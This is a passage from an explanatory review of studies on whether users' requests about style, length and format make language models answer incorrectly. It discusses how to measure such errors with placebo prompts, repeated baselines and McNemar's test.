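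Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped the judges only slightly, so finding the information was not their main difficulty. The form of the question mattered more. When judges scored each response alone from 1 to 5, they gave the appropriate response a higher score than the faulty one in 63% of pairs and the same score in 35.9%. When they saw both responses and picked the better one, they were right 89% of the time. PERG's judge also sees two responses, but it scores only one of them, and the other may follow the preference at least as well.

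These figures probably overstate the errors of a judge like PERG's. That judge is shown each preference as a single sentence, whereas Liu and colleagues' judges had to work out which parts of a long history still applied. Their scenarios are also more about what an assistant should recommend than how it should present a fact. Because they kept the paired responses similar in factual correctness, the results don't show whether a wrong answer makes a judge rate style lower.

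### Separate graders and human checks

The safest design uses separate graders for correctness and for the preference. The correctness grader gets the accepted answer and the model's final answer, but not the preference or the surrounding prose. The preference grader gets the preference and one response at a time, but not the accepted answer or any label showing which run the response came from. Where possible, the evaluator also removes the line that names the chosen option from the preference grader's copy of the response. Where a program can check the preference, the evaluator uses it instead of the preference grader.

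Separate requests are a precaution and do not guarantee accurate grades. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, graded one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects, but their main conclusions were the same when judges read all the criteria at once. They also found that automatic judges tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of assistant replies, the judges' average agreement with each other was 0.66 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, while their agreement with human labels was 0.31. A second LLM is therefore a poor substitute for a human check.

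Those checks need to cover all four cells of the grid. Double failures are so rare for GPT-4.1 that a random sample of 200 responses would probably contain none. Drawing 50 responses from each cell, or all of them if the cell has fewer, would show whether the judge treats right and wrong answers differently. The evaluator then has to weight the results by the size of each cell. Reviewers should not know which cell a response came from, and at least two should rate each response because human judgements vary too. Liu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 83.5% of their judgements, a kappa of 0.72.

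## How to tell whether the preference caused the wrong answer

Even with perfect grading, a breakage error shows only that an answer was right in one run and wrong in another. The preference caused the error only if the model would otherwise have answered correctly again, and some answers change between runs anyway. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how many breakage errors would occur if the preference had no effect.

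### Why an inert preference still produces breakage

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets half of them right every time and each of the others right 60% of the time, so in the first run it gets about 500 + 300 = 800 right. The evaluator keeps those 800 and runs the same prompt again. The 500 reliable answers stay right, but the model misses about 40% of the other 300, or 120 questions. The breakage rate is about 120 / 800 = 15%, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

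The model scores 80% in both runs. In the second run, it correctly answers 120 (60%) of the 200 questions it missed the first time, which offsets the 120 it newly gets wrong. The breakage rate leaves out those gains. If we select only questions the model got right the first time, we include some it got right by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next run. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

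If *p* is the chance that the model answers a given question correctly in any one run, then the breakage to expect from an identical second run is:

expected breakage = average of *p*(1 − *p*) / average of *p*

In the example, expected breakage is (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.24) / 0.8 = 15%. Questions that the model always or never gets right add nothing to the numerator, so the result depends on how many questions the model is unsure about. For a model that guesses among four options, expected breakage is 75%. SmolLM3-3B, a small model tested by Lee and colleagues, scored 22.9% on a four-option science test, slightly worse than guessing, so a very high flip rate there would be weak evidence that the requested format caused the wrong answers. The same reasoning weakens PERG's finding that larger models are more robust, because larger models may lose fewer answers partly because they are sure of more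 of them.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how misleading this selection can be. Cacioli asked two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 2,000 exam questions, each ten times, and excluded questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the 187 remaining questions that the older version got right at least 80% of the time, the newer version did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Of the 454 that the older version got right at most 20% of the time, the newer version did reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but an evaluator who looked only at the older version's successes would have concluded that the update made the model much worse. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a score near 100% has little room to rise.

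### Why greedy decoding does not remove the problem

With greedy decoding, repeating an identical prompt should give an identical response, so the second run in the example would show no breakage. But the preference run uses a different prompt. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 51% and option C 49%. Greedy decoding picks B every time, so the baseline looks stable even though the choice was close. Adding a few words about anything could shift two percentage points from B to C, and the model would then pick C every time.

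Cacioli compared single greedy runs with the ten-sample results for the two Llama versions. Of the 329 questions whose answers changed between greedy runs, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change across the ten samples. The greedy runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that showed a reliable change.

Greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The order can depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests the server is handling. When the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, these small differences can change which one the model picks.

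A company can also change the systems behind a model it hosts. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, first recorded 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard mathematics problems with a long formatting instruction. Later reruns of the same condition gave 60% and 63%, while the model's scores with other prompts stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's side. If the baseline had been run before such a change and the preference condition after it, researchers would have wrongly blamed the preference for a loss of 30 points. Running prompts with and without the preference in the same period, in mixed order, reduces this risk.

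### What placebo prompts reveal

A placebo prompt changes the length or wording of a prompt without adding a relevant preference. PERG includes a test that comes close to this. Okite and colleagues gave six models five preferences unrelated to the questions, including a liking for vegan skincare and a dislike of team-building retreats, to test whether the models could disregard them. The results also show how much breakage occurs with irrelevant preferences.

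| Model | Breakage with one relevant preference | Breakage with five irrelevant preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 16.8% | 20.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 17.3% | 17.8% |
| Janus-7B | 21.9% | 44.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3% | 20.6% |

Only Mistral-7B clearly lost more correct answers with a relevant preference than with an irrelevant one. For Llama3-70B, asking for brevity or examples caused no more wrong answers than mentioning skincare. If almost any added text would have changed the answer, rewording the preference is unlikely to help.

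These irrelevant preferences are an imperfect placebo because there are five of them and only one relevant preference. Two of the five also contradict each other, since the user dislikes self-paced learning but prefers it to scheduled classes. A long, inconsistent list may cause more wrong answers than one neutral sentence would, so the right-hand column could overstate the background rate.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, controlled for length more closely. Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of previously solved tasks that a model still solves after they add constraints drawn from its own successful answers. For the control, they had a language model pad each mathematics problem to the length of the constrained version without adding facts, hints or requirements. All runs used greedy decoding.

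| Model | Still solved with longer paraphrase | Still solved with constraints | Paraphrase loss as a share of constraint loss (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 58% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 70% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 52% |

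On average, the models lost 5.4% of their successes with the paraphrase and 10.6% with the constraints. The paraphrase alone produced about half as much loss, which is too much to call "negligible", as Qi and colleagues do. Their broader conclusion is better supported, because every model lost more with the constraints than with the paraphrase, by between 2.9 and 8.0 points. Only that difference is evidence that the constraints themselves caused losses, since the paraphrase loss combines ordinary instability, the effect of longer text and any mistakes that the paraphrasing model introduced.

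Matching length is not enough when a request also changes what the model has to write. Fan's formatting instruction asks for JSON, a structured format that programs can read, with fields for the known values, the strategy, each step and a check of the result. The ordinary prompt only tells the model to think step by step, so a drop in accuracy could come from the extra analysis or from writing it as JSON. Fan therefore wrote an information-matched prose prompt, which asks for the same analysis in labelled sections of ordinary text.

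GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with the ordinary prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with JSON. About 9 points of that 28-point loss appeared with the detailed prose prompt, and the other 19 appeared with the switch to JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with all three prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7%, 80.7% and 52.5%, but most of the 28-point drop between the detailed prose prompt and JSON came from incomplete responses. It reached the output limit before finishing 49% of its JSON responses, and with four times the limit it scored 84.0% with JSON.

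The same method would work for many user preferences. To test whether a request for a table causes errors, an evaluator could ask for the same facts in paragraphs. If the evaluator used a neutral sentence of equal length instead, they couldn't tell whether the table or the extra facts had caused the errors.

### Counting gains as well as losses

A preference that only makes a model choose again on questions it is unsure about will make some correct answers wrong and fix some wrong ones. In the overall PERG results, the fixed answers offset most of the newly wrong ones for Llama3-70B and outnumbered them for DeepSeek-R1-70B.

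Counting gains and losses for the placebo as well is much more informative than counting breakage alone. The next table covers MMLU, PERG's largest source of questions. All figures are per 100 baseline-correct answers. The gains are calculated from the published breakage and performance variation rates, so they could be off by a few tenths.

| Model | Lost, relevant preference | Gained, relevant preference | Lost, irrelevant preferences | Gained, irrelevant preferences |
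|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 6.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.3 | 7.0 | 15.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 18.0 | 18.5 | 21.9 | 18.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 18.2 | 13.0 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Janus-7B | 24.7 | 46.2 | 51.3 | 25.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 15.8 | 21.4 | 21.9 |

Mistral-7B provides the strongest evidence that preferences caused real harm. Irrelevant preferences changed many of its answers but left its accuracy about the same, while with relevant preferences it lost 11.5 more correct answers per 100 than it gained. Llama3-8B lost 18 correct answers per 100 with a relevant preference, but it gained just as many, so its accuracy didn't fall.

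The calculation also shows a probable fault in the PERG data. On CommonsenseQA, the published rates imply that irrelevant preferences multiplied the number of correct answers by between 1.7 and 2.8 for Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Janus-7B and Mixtral. An error in scoring the baseline, or in matching it to the later run, is more likely than a real improvement from irrelevant preferences. The overall rates for irrelevant preferences include these results, so the MMLU figures are safer to use for those four models.

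Lee and colleagues' study of output formats shows the same gap between flips and accuracy. When they asked six open models for a format such as JSON, 24.1% of previously correct answers became wrong, or 25.9% when software also enforced the format. Average accuracy fell less, from 61.5% to 57.3% without enforcement and 55.7% with it. If these averages cover the same runs, roughly 15 in every 100 questions went from right to wrong and 10 or 11 went the other way. The researchers took one random sample per question, at a setting that allows considerable variation, so many of these flips would probably have happened without the format request.

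Gains in accuracy need the same scrutiny as losses. One model in that study, Olmo 3.1 32B, answered 16% of a set of logic puzzles with low-effort guesses when it could write freely. Formats that required a reasoning section prevented these guesses. The apparent benefit of formatting mostly disappeared when the researchers removed those responses.

### Testing whether losses outnumber gains

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether an imbalance between losses and gains is larger than chance would easily produce. It suits this problem because both runs use the same questions. A worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on 20 tasks:

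| | Right with new method | Wrong with new method |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with old method** | 7 | 1 |
| **Wrong with old method** | 8 | 4 |

The methods agree on 11 tasks, so those tasks don't help show which method is better. On the other nine, the new method gains eight and loses one. If neither method were better, each of the nine would be like a coin toss. Nine tosses split 8–1 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 3.9% of the time. This percentage is the p-value, and researchers usually treat a value below 5% as evidence of a real difference. For larger counts, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the common approximation (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of losses and *c* the number of gains. A result above about 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 5%.

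Fan's results for Claude Opus 4.7 show why this test is more informative than a breakage rate. On 133 competition mathematics problems, asking for JSON lost ten right answers and gained three. On 500 mathematics problems from a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, it lost 41 and gained 40. The breakage rate, calculated from these counts, is about 8% on the first set and 28% on the second, but accuracy fell by 5.3 points on the first and barely changed on the second. The p-value for the 5.3-point drop is 0.092, so 13 changed answers are too few to show whether asking for JSON caused it. Fan got a p-value of 0.024 by pooling the competition problems with a science test, but chose that combination after seeing the results, and adding the hardest set raises the p-value to 0.17.

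Running many tests also produces some low p-values by chance. Lee and colleagues ran McNemar's test on 144 combinations of model, task, format and decoding method. If the formats had no effect, about seven of those tests would give p-values below 0.05. They found 72 significant losses and four significant gains. This is strong evidence that the formats did harm, though the 24% flip rate greatly overstates how much.

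A test that compares a baseline run with a preference run has to include questions the model got wrong at baseline, because gains can come only from those. Qi and colleagues discarded such questions, so SustainScore can only record losses. An evaluator can still use questions the model got right at baseline to compare a preference run with a placebo run, as long as they didn't use either of those two runs to select the questions. Regression to the mean then affects both runs in the same way.

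Kübler and colleagues' analysis also helps with choosing the number of questions. When there is no real difference, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(flip rate / number of questions), where the flip rate is the share of all questions that flip in either direction. With 1,000 questions and a 20% flip rate, this is √(0.2 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so a true change of one point would usually go undetected.

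McNemar's test can show that a preference corrects about as many answers as it breaks, but not that every change was random. For example, a request for brevity might reliably make 40 algebra answers wrong and 40 trivia answers right, and only repeated runs of the same questions would show this. The cat question from TruthfulQA also needs repeated runs, because one right answer without the preference and one wrong answer with it don't establish that the preference caused the error. Ten right answers out of ten without the preference and two out of ten with it would be much better evidence.

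### Separating wrong answers from scoring faults

Sometimes a preference appears to have caused a wrong answer when the error is in the grading. The model may give the correct answer in a format that the scoring program can't read, which is more likely when the preference is about presentation.

Okite and colleagues call a response without a readable option a delivery failure. When they stated a preference, the rate of these failures rose by more than 40% for eight of 12 models. This relative increase could be from 1% to 1.4% or from 10% to 14%, and it doesn't show how much of the breakage was unreadable output. The instructions for PERG's backup grader, GPT-4o mini, don't include a "no answer" choice, so it may assign a letter to a response that never reached a conclusion.

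Unreadable baseline responses cause the opposite error, because a readable answer in the preference run looks like a gain. DeepSeek-R1-70B was one of only two models whose delivery failures did not increase with a preference, and some of its many gains may have arisen this way.

Qi and colleagues separate reasoning errors from what they call output specification errors, in which the model finds the right solution but breaks a requirement about the output. One task asked for a function named "are_intervals_intersecting", with an added constraint that a function or variable name include the word "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash added the word to that function's name. The logic was correct, but a program looking for the original name would not find it. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calculated that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122. SustainScore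 counts both as failures, but only the second is a wrong answer in the ordinary sense.

Mathematics is especially prone to such faults because the same answer can be written in many ways. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Lee and colleagues' text-matching program rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the accepted answer was "3,5,7", and "864" where it was "864 in²". When they replaced the program with an LLM judge, the average loss from formatting fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original loss came from the scoring.

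A low rate of unreadable responses can also be misleading. Fan reports no parsing failures, but the scoring program takes the last number in a response when it can't find a labelled answer. If the response ran out of space, that number may come from the middle of a calculation. An evaluator should record whether each response was complete as well as whether the program extracted something from it.

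### A minimum design

An evaluator who wants to attribute wrong answers to a preference needs at least the following:

1. Repeat the baseline. Use one run to select the questions that the model answers correctly, and separate runs to measure how often those answers change anyway. Cacioli found that three samples per question gave fairly reliable scores for small models. Sample with some randomness, because greedy repeats hide uncertainty.
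2. Include a placebo of the same length, in the same place and with the same kind of wording as the preference. Several different placebos are better than one, in case one of them happens to affect the answers. If the preference calls for extra content, add a prompt that asks for that content in another form.
3. Run all the prompts in the same period, in mixed order, with the same settings and enough room for the model to finish.
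4. Count losses and gains on the full set of questions, and use McNemar's test to compare the preference with the placebo.
5. Record unscorable responses separately from wrong ones, in every run.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly in the selection run. It then gets 80 of them wrong in a second baseline run, 95 in the placebo run and 130 in the preference run. PERG's formula would give 13% breakage. Of those 13 percentage points, eight appear without any change to the prompt, and another 1.5 appear when the evaluator adds irrelevant text. That leaves 3.5 points for the preference. If 75 questions are wrong only with the preference and 40 are wrong only with the placebo, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

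Now suppose 30 of the 130 failures are unscorable. The breakage rate is 13% if they are counted as wrong and 10.3% (100 / 970) if they are left out. The evaluator should report both figures and read a sample of the 30 responses. If the preference made the model stop before answering, dropping these responses without comment would hide a real problem. If the answers were there and the program missed them, counting them all as wrong would overstate the harm.

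## How requests about style, length and format lead to wrong answers

A preference about presentation doesn't change the correct answer, so it is not obvious why it should lead a model to a wrong one. Okite and colleagues looked for reasons in the wrong responses. Researchers have since varied constraints, output formats and length more directly. Their results suggest that accuracy depends a lot on how much reasoning the model can do, and whether it has to meet the request while still working out the answer.

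### Three kinds of breakage

Okite and colleagues describe three kinds of breakage error but don't report how common each one is. Some errors occur because the model follows the preference instead of answering correctly. One CommonsenseQA question is about where people have to carry books all day, and the accepted answer is a university. When the user dislikes uncreative responses, the model picks "large city" and invents a book-loving superhero. The researchers describe the error on the cat question the same way.

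In other cases, the preference leads the model to add reasoning that goes wrong. One TruthfulQA question is "Can people be possessed by evil spirits?" With no preference, the model answers in about 120 words that possession isn't real and that no evidence supports it. When the user prefers context and background information, the response is twice as long. It describes beliefs about possession in various cultures and mentions that psychologists may see possession as a metaphor for mental illness, then picks "Yes, people can be possessed by evil spirits" as the most neutral option. The background is reasonable, but in supplying it the model shifts from whether possession happens to whether people believe in it.

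The remaining kind of error is a general disruption of the model's reasoning. In one example, the model has to pick the false statement about simple random samples, and the accepted answer is the statement that a sample must be reasonably large. The user prefers a summary of key points before the answer. The model summarises the topic correctly and recognises that this statement is false, but then also calls a true statement false and gives that one as its answer.

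These labels describe the finished text and may not identify the cause of the wrong answer. A language model writes its response in order, so text that comes after the chosen option cannot have caused the choice. In the cat response, the stories come after the option, and the superhero also appears only after "large city". The statistics response opens with the wrong option, before the summary that the user wanted first. Of these four examples, only the evil-spirits response puts the extra material before the choice.

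Okite and colleagues also sorted the preferences by type. On TruthfulQA, most models lost the fewest correct answers when users asked for clarity or concision, and more when users asked for context, practical examples or structured explanations. MMLU showed no consistent pattern. The researchers suggest that requests for context make models overthink short, simple questions.

The evidence that requests for context cause more wrong answers than other preferences do is weak. Llama3-70B lost 3.1% of its correct TruthfulQA answers, which is at most 25 responses spread over 14 preferences. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because PERG pairs each question with only one preference. If the requests for context happened to be paired with trickier questions, every model would show the same pattern.

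Another experiment in the paper partly tests the overthinking explanation. The researchers told five models to think step by step as well as follow the preference. On TruthfulQA, breakage halved for Mistral-7B, from 20.5% to 10.4%, and fell slightly for Llama3-8B. It didn't change for Mixtral, and it rose for Llama3-70B (from 3.1% to 4.1%) and Janus (from 14.2% to 19.8%). The instruction also reminded models to be correct, which may have helped. Even so, if extra reasoning usually did harm on these questions, most of the five models should have done worse, and only two did.

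### Constraints the model has already met

A request might also cause errors because the model can't satisfy it and solve the problem at the same time. Qi and colleagues designed SustainScore, published in January 2026, to rule this out by drawing every added constraint from the model's own successful answer. Each task gets five constraints, covering the answer's length, a keyword, its method, its style and its structure. Short programs extracted the length and keyword constraints, and a language model described the rest. In a manual check, 195 of 200 constraints matched the original answer, so in nearly every case the model could have succeeded by repeating that answer.

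All 21 models lost some of their successes. The table gives the percentage of successes that six of the models kept. The multi-step questions require a model to combine several facts.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-step questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
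| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5 | 73.0 | 86.6 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

GPT-4.1-mini kept only half its successes on code, although it scored 90.9% on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. The low code scores may not reflect bad reasoning, since they can include failures like the renamed function described earlier. The multi-step scores have different weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 45.1% of those questions correctly to begin with, so some of its successes may have been lucky. Qi and colleagues also ran their length-matched control only on mathematics.

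They also tested one constraint at a time on the 15 smaller models. The last column here, added for comparison, is the average of those models' published scores with all five constraints.

| Task | Length | Keyword | Style | Method | Structure | All five (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 90.3 | 87.0 |
| Multi-step questions | 70.1 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 68.4 |
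| Code | 73.9 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 63.9 |

On mathematics, one constraint lowers accuracy almost as much as five. The reason may be that any change to the prompt changes some answers, which fits the earlier finding that a longer paraphrase alone produced about half the loss. This seems likelier than each constraint using up part of the model's ability, because five should then lower accuracy far more than one. On code, accuracy does fall further when constraints are combined, perhaps because each one adds another way to fail a strict test.

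A separate mathematics test shows that models can meet a constraint and still get the answer wrong. Qi and colleagues required eight models to include between one and 16 keywords. On average, the models satisfied over 94% of these requirements but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. Most of the decline came with the first five keywords.

To look for a mechanism, the researchers measured attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier text as it produces each new piece. At each step, they identified the smallest set of tokens (words or parts of words) that received half of the attention. They then calculated a score by dividing the constraints' share of that set by their share of the whole text, so constraints that make up 20% of the text and 40% of the set score 2. In seven models, failed responses had higher scores than successful ones, and the gap widened towards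 the end of the response.

Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints interferes with reasoning, but the result is only a correlation. A hard problem might cause both the wrong answer and the extra attention. A model that has already made a mistake might also try to fit in a missing keyword near the end of its response, which would explain why the gap widens late. To show that attention causes the failures, researchers would have to reduce it artificially and see whether the model then answers correctly.

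### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Constrained decoding forces a model to produce a format such as JSON by blocking every token that would break the format's rules. Many researchers had blamed it for the lower accuracy of structured answers. In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee and colleagues gave models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding to separate its effect from the effect of asking for the format.

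Asking six open models for a specific format lowered their accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. About 70% of the loss therefore came from the request. The effect was significant in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 it was present without enforcement.

The next table gives each model's average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on science questions, mathematics and logic puzzles. The averages cover several versions of the prompt. Enforcement for Claude and Grok applies only to JSON.

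| Model | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (open) | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (open) | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (open) | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B (open) | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B (open) | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (open) | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano (closed) | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | +1.2 | +1.6 |
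| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | +2.5 | +4.3 |

Enforcing a format has a larger effect in some cases than on average. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points when asked to answer in JSON and 12.7 when the format was enforced. GPT-5.4-nano lost 2.7 points on mathematics when asked for XML, another structured format, but 59.4 when software enforced it. With enforcement, its answers became shorter, and it often wrote a placeholder instead of a result, such as a note that it would proceed to solve the problem by algebra.

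The request alone did not reduce accuracy on average for the three newer closed models, so a format request doesn't have to make answers worse. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast became more accurate on logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues think the required reasoning field helped these models apply the clues more reliably. Without JSON, Nemotron often began its answer to a puzzle with a table and filled in the cells before working through the clues. JSON made it reason first, and its accuracy rose. A user who asks for a table could therefore lower accuracy by leading a model to fill in the cells before it reasons.

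Format requests may cause wrong answers by reducing how much models reason. In about 110,000 pairs of free and structured responses, 71% of the structured ones were shorter, typically by 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong least often when the length barely changed, and more than 40% of the time when it changed most. Question difficulty could explain some of this pattern, because models tend to write more on hard questions, where the format can cut more text and the answers are less stable anyway. Letting models think before they write the structured answer removed most of the loss on these tasks, which is better evidence that reduced reasoning was a cause.

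### Running out of room and competing for capacity

Fan argued in June 2026 that how much a format hurts performance depends on how much spare capacity the model has. On hard mathematics problems, the long JSON instruction barely lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, but it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's by 36 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 28, for different reasons.

Haiku's JSON score was low mostly because its answers ran out of tokens. Raising the limit from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 brought the score up to 81.7%. With 8,192 tokens, it was still 4.7 points below Haiku's ordinary score but slightly above its score for the same detailed analysis in prose, so JSON itself may not have lowered the score once Haiku had enough tokens.

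Sonnet avoided this problem by writing less. On 77 problems that both models solved without a format, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665. The two were about equally accurate, but Haiku had much less space left for the extra fields.

GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and quadrupling it raised the JSON score only from 34% to 36%. Fan attributes this loss to competition for capacity. A model writing JSON has to track brackets, quotation marks and field order while it works out the mathematics, and a weaker model does both worse. Fan then varied how much the JSON instruction demanded. The "light" version asks for one reasoning field and an answer, and the "heavy" version is the full instruction.

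| Model | No format | Answer only | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

Sonnet's 93.0% is from the original run and excludes the reruns that scored much lower, which Fan attributes to a change by the provider. None of the four models lost more than a point with the light version, so JSON syntax alone did little harm. GPT-4o-mini's losses grew with the number and complexity of the fields, as Fan's explanation predicts. But the heavier versions also have longer prompts and ask for more analysis, so the table can't show that tracking the syntax caused the errors.

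Fan also classified 81 problems that three models solved without a required format but got wrong with the heavy one. Haiku left out reasoning steps in 20 of its 35 failures, though many of those responses may have hit the length limit. GPT-4o usually kept the right approach, but arithmetic mistakes account for 12 of its 21 failures. Those mistakes could come from solving the problem and following the format at the same time, but they could also be ordinary variation between runs.

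"Capacity" is still loosely defined. Fan first measures it by accuracy, but Haiku and Sonnet had nearly the same accuracy and very different losses from the format. Fan then says the two models differ in surplus capacity, but this is hard to test if the only sign of a surplus is that the format did no harm. Token use is a better measure because an evaluator can check it before adding the format.

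Fan's evidence that formats can harm even the strongest models has a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME, a high school mathematics competition, but the drop is too small to rule out chance. It also fits poorly with Fan's advice that formats are safe on tasks where a model scores above 90% without one. That advice is too simple if the drop is real; otherwise, Fan has yet to show that formats harm a model this strong.

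Lee and colleagues tested the same Haiku model and found no loss. Their limit was 8,192 tokens, and their formats asked only for reasoning and an answer, much like Fan's light version. Their mathematics problems also covered a range of difficulty, while Fan used only the hardest level. These differences are enough to explain the disagreement.

### Why some researchers find no effect

Yuan and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical. According to Fan's summary, they used causal inference, a set of methods for separating causes from associations, and found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

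Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 41 of 48 comparisons on mathematics questions, but in only 7 of 48 on science questions. The choice of task can therefore determine whether a study seems to show that requests about style, length or format reduce accuracy. The science test could also miss a moderate loss of accuracy because it has only 198 questions.

The effect of format also depends on how difficult the task is. On easy school mathematics, the four models Fan tested scored between 87% and 97% in every format, and none of the differences between formats was significant. Fan sees this as consistent with the null results.

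The effects of a format can also cancel out across subjects. Answering in JSON raised Haiku's overall score by 2.3 points on a test covering law, physics and philosophy. Haiku gained 15 points on law, where the format made it examine each option, but lost 13 on physics, where it had to derive the answer step by step. An analyst who looked only at the average would see almost no effect.

The sceptical result counts against a general claim that formats harm reasoning, but formats that are hard to follow may still cause some models to make errors on multi-step problems.

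### Requests for brevity

Brevity is probably the most familiar preference, and its effects depend heavily on the question. In Phare, Le Jeune and colleagues used 876 prompts based on satirical or misleading material in English, French and Spanish. About half came with ordinary instructions, and the rest included instructions to answer briefly or in a few words. One question is which country plans to deploy elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. No country has such a plan, but one sample answer names Italy and describes a secret agreement with the French president.

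Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20%:

| Result with brief instructions | Models (p-value after correction for multiple tests) |
|---|---|
| Significantly worse | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro (all below 0.0001); Mistral Small 3.1 (0.0001); Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2 (0.0004); Llama 3.1 405B (0.002); Llama 4 Maverick (0.003); GPT-4o (0.008); DeepSeek V3, March 2025 version (0.015) |
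| No significant change | DeepSeek V3, original version (0.15); Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.37); GPT-4o mini (0.46); Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B (0.77); Qwen 2.5 Max (0.82) |

A smaller p-value means stronger evidence of a difference, not necessarily a larger difference. These figures also don't give a breakage rate, because the test compares only totals.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves no room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim. But a model can reject one briefly, as in "No country has such a plan." The model may instead fail because a "which country" question calls for a name, and when told to use a few words, it gives one before checking the premise.

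This could explain why PERG found requests for clarity and concision relatively harmless on TruthfulQA, which also tests false beliefs. PERG's questions are multiple choice, so the model can reject the myth by picking a prewritten option. In Phare, the model has to identify the false premise and write the denial itself.

Asking for brevity may reduce correctness only slightly on everyday tasks. Morishige and Koshihara (2025), in *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases*, told three OpenAI models to write "as concisely as possible" on 160 prompts for tasks including drafting, programming and looking up information. An LLM judge's scores rose by about 12 points out of 100 for concision and fell by 1.7 for correctness. The judge compared each response with a reference answer written without any request for brevity, so some of the drop in correctness may reflect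 missing detail rather than errors.

The effect can be far larger when a request for brevity makes the model leave out its reasoning. Fan's "answer only" condition, which is close to a user saying "just give me the answer", cut GPT-4o's score on hard mathematics from 56.3% to 17.0%. Adding one field for reasoning brought the score to 58.7%. The two Claude models' scores didn't fall in the answer-only condition.

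None of these experiments shows that asking for brevity makes answers more accurate. It might on questions like the one about evil spirits, where extra background led the model to a wrong answer.

### When breakage is likely

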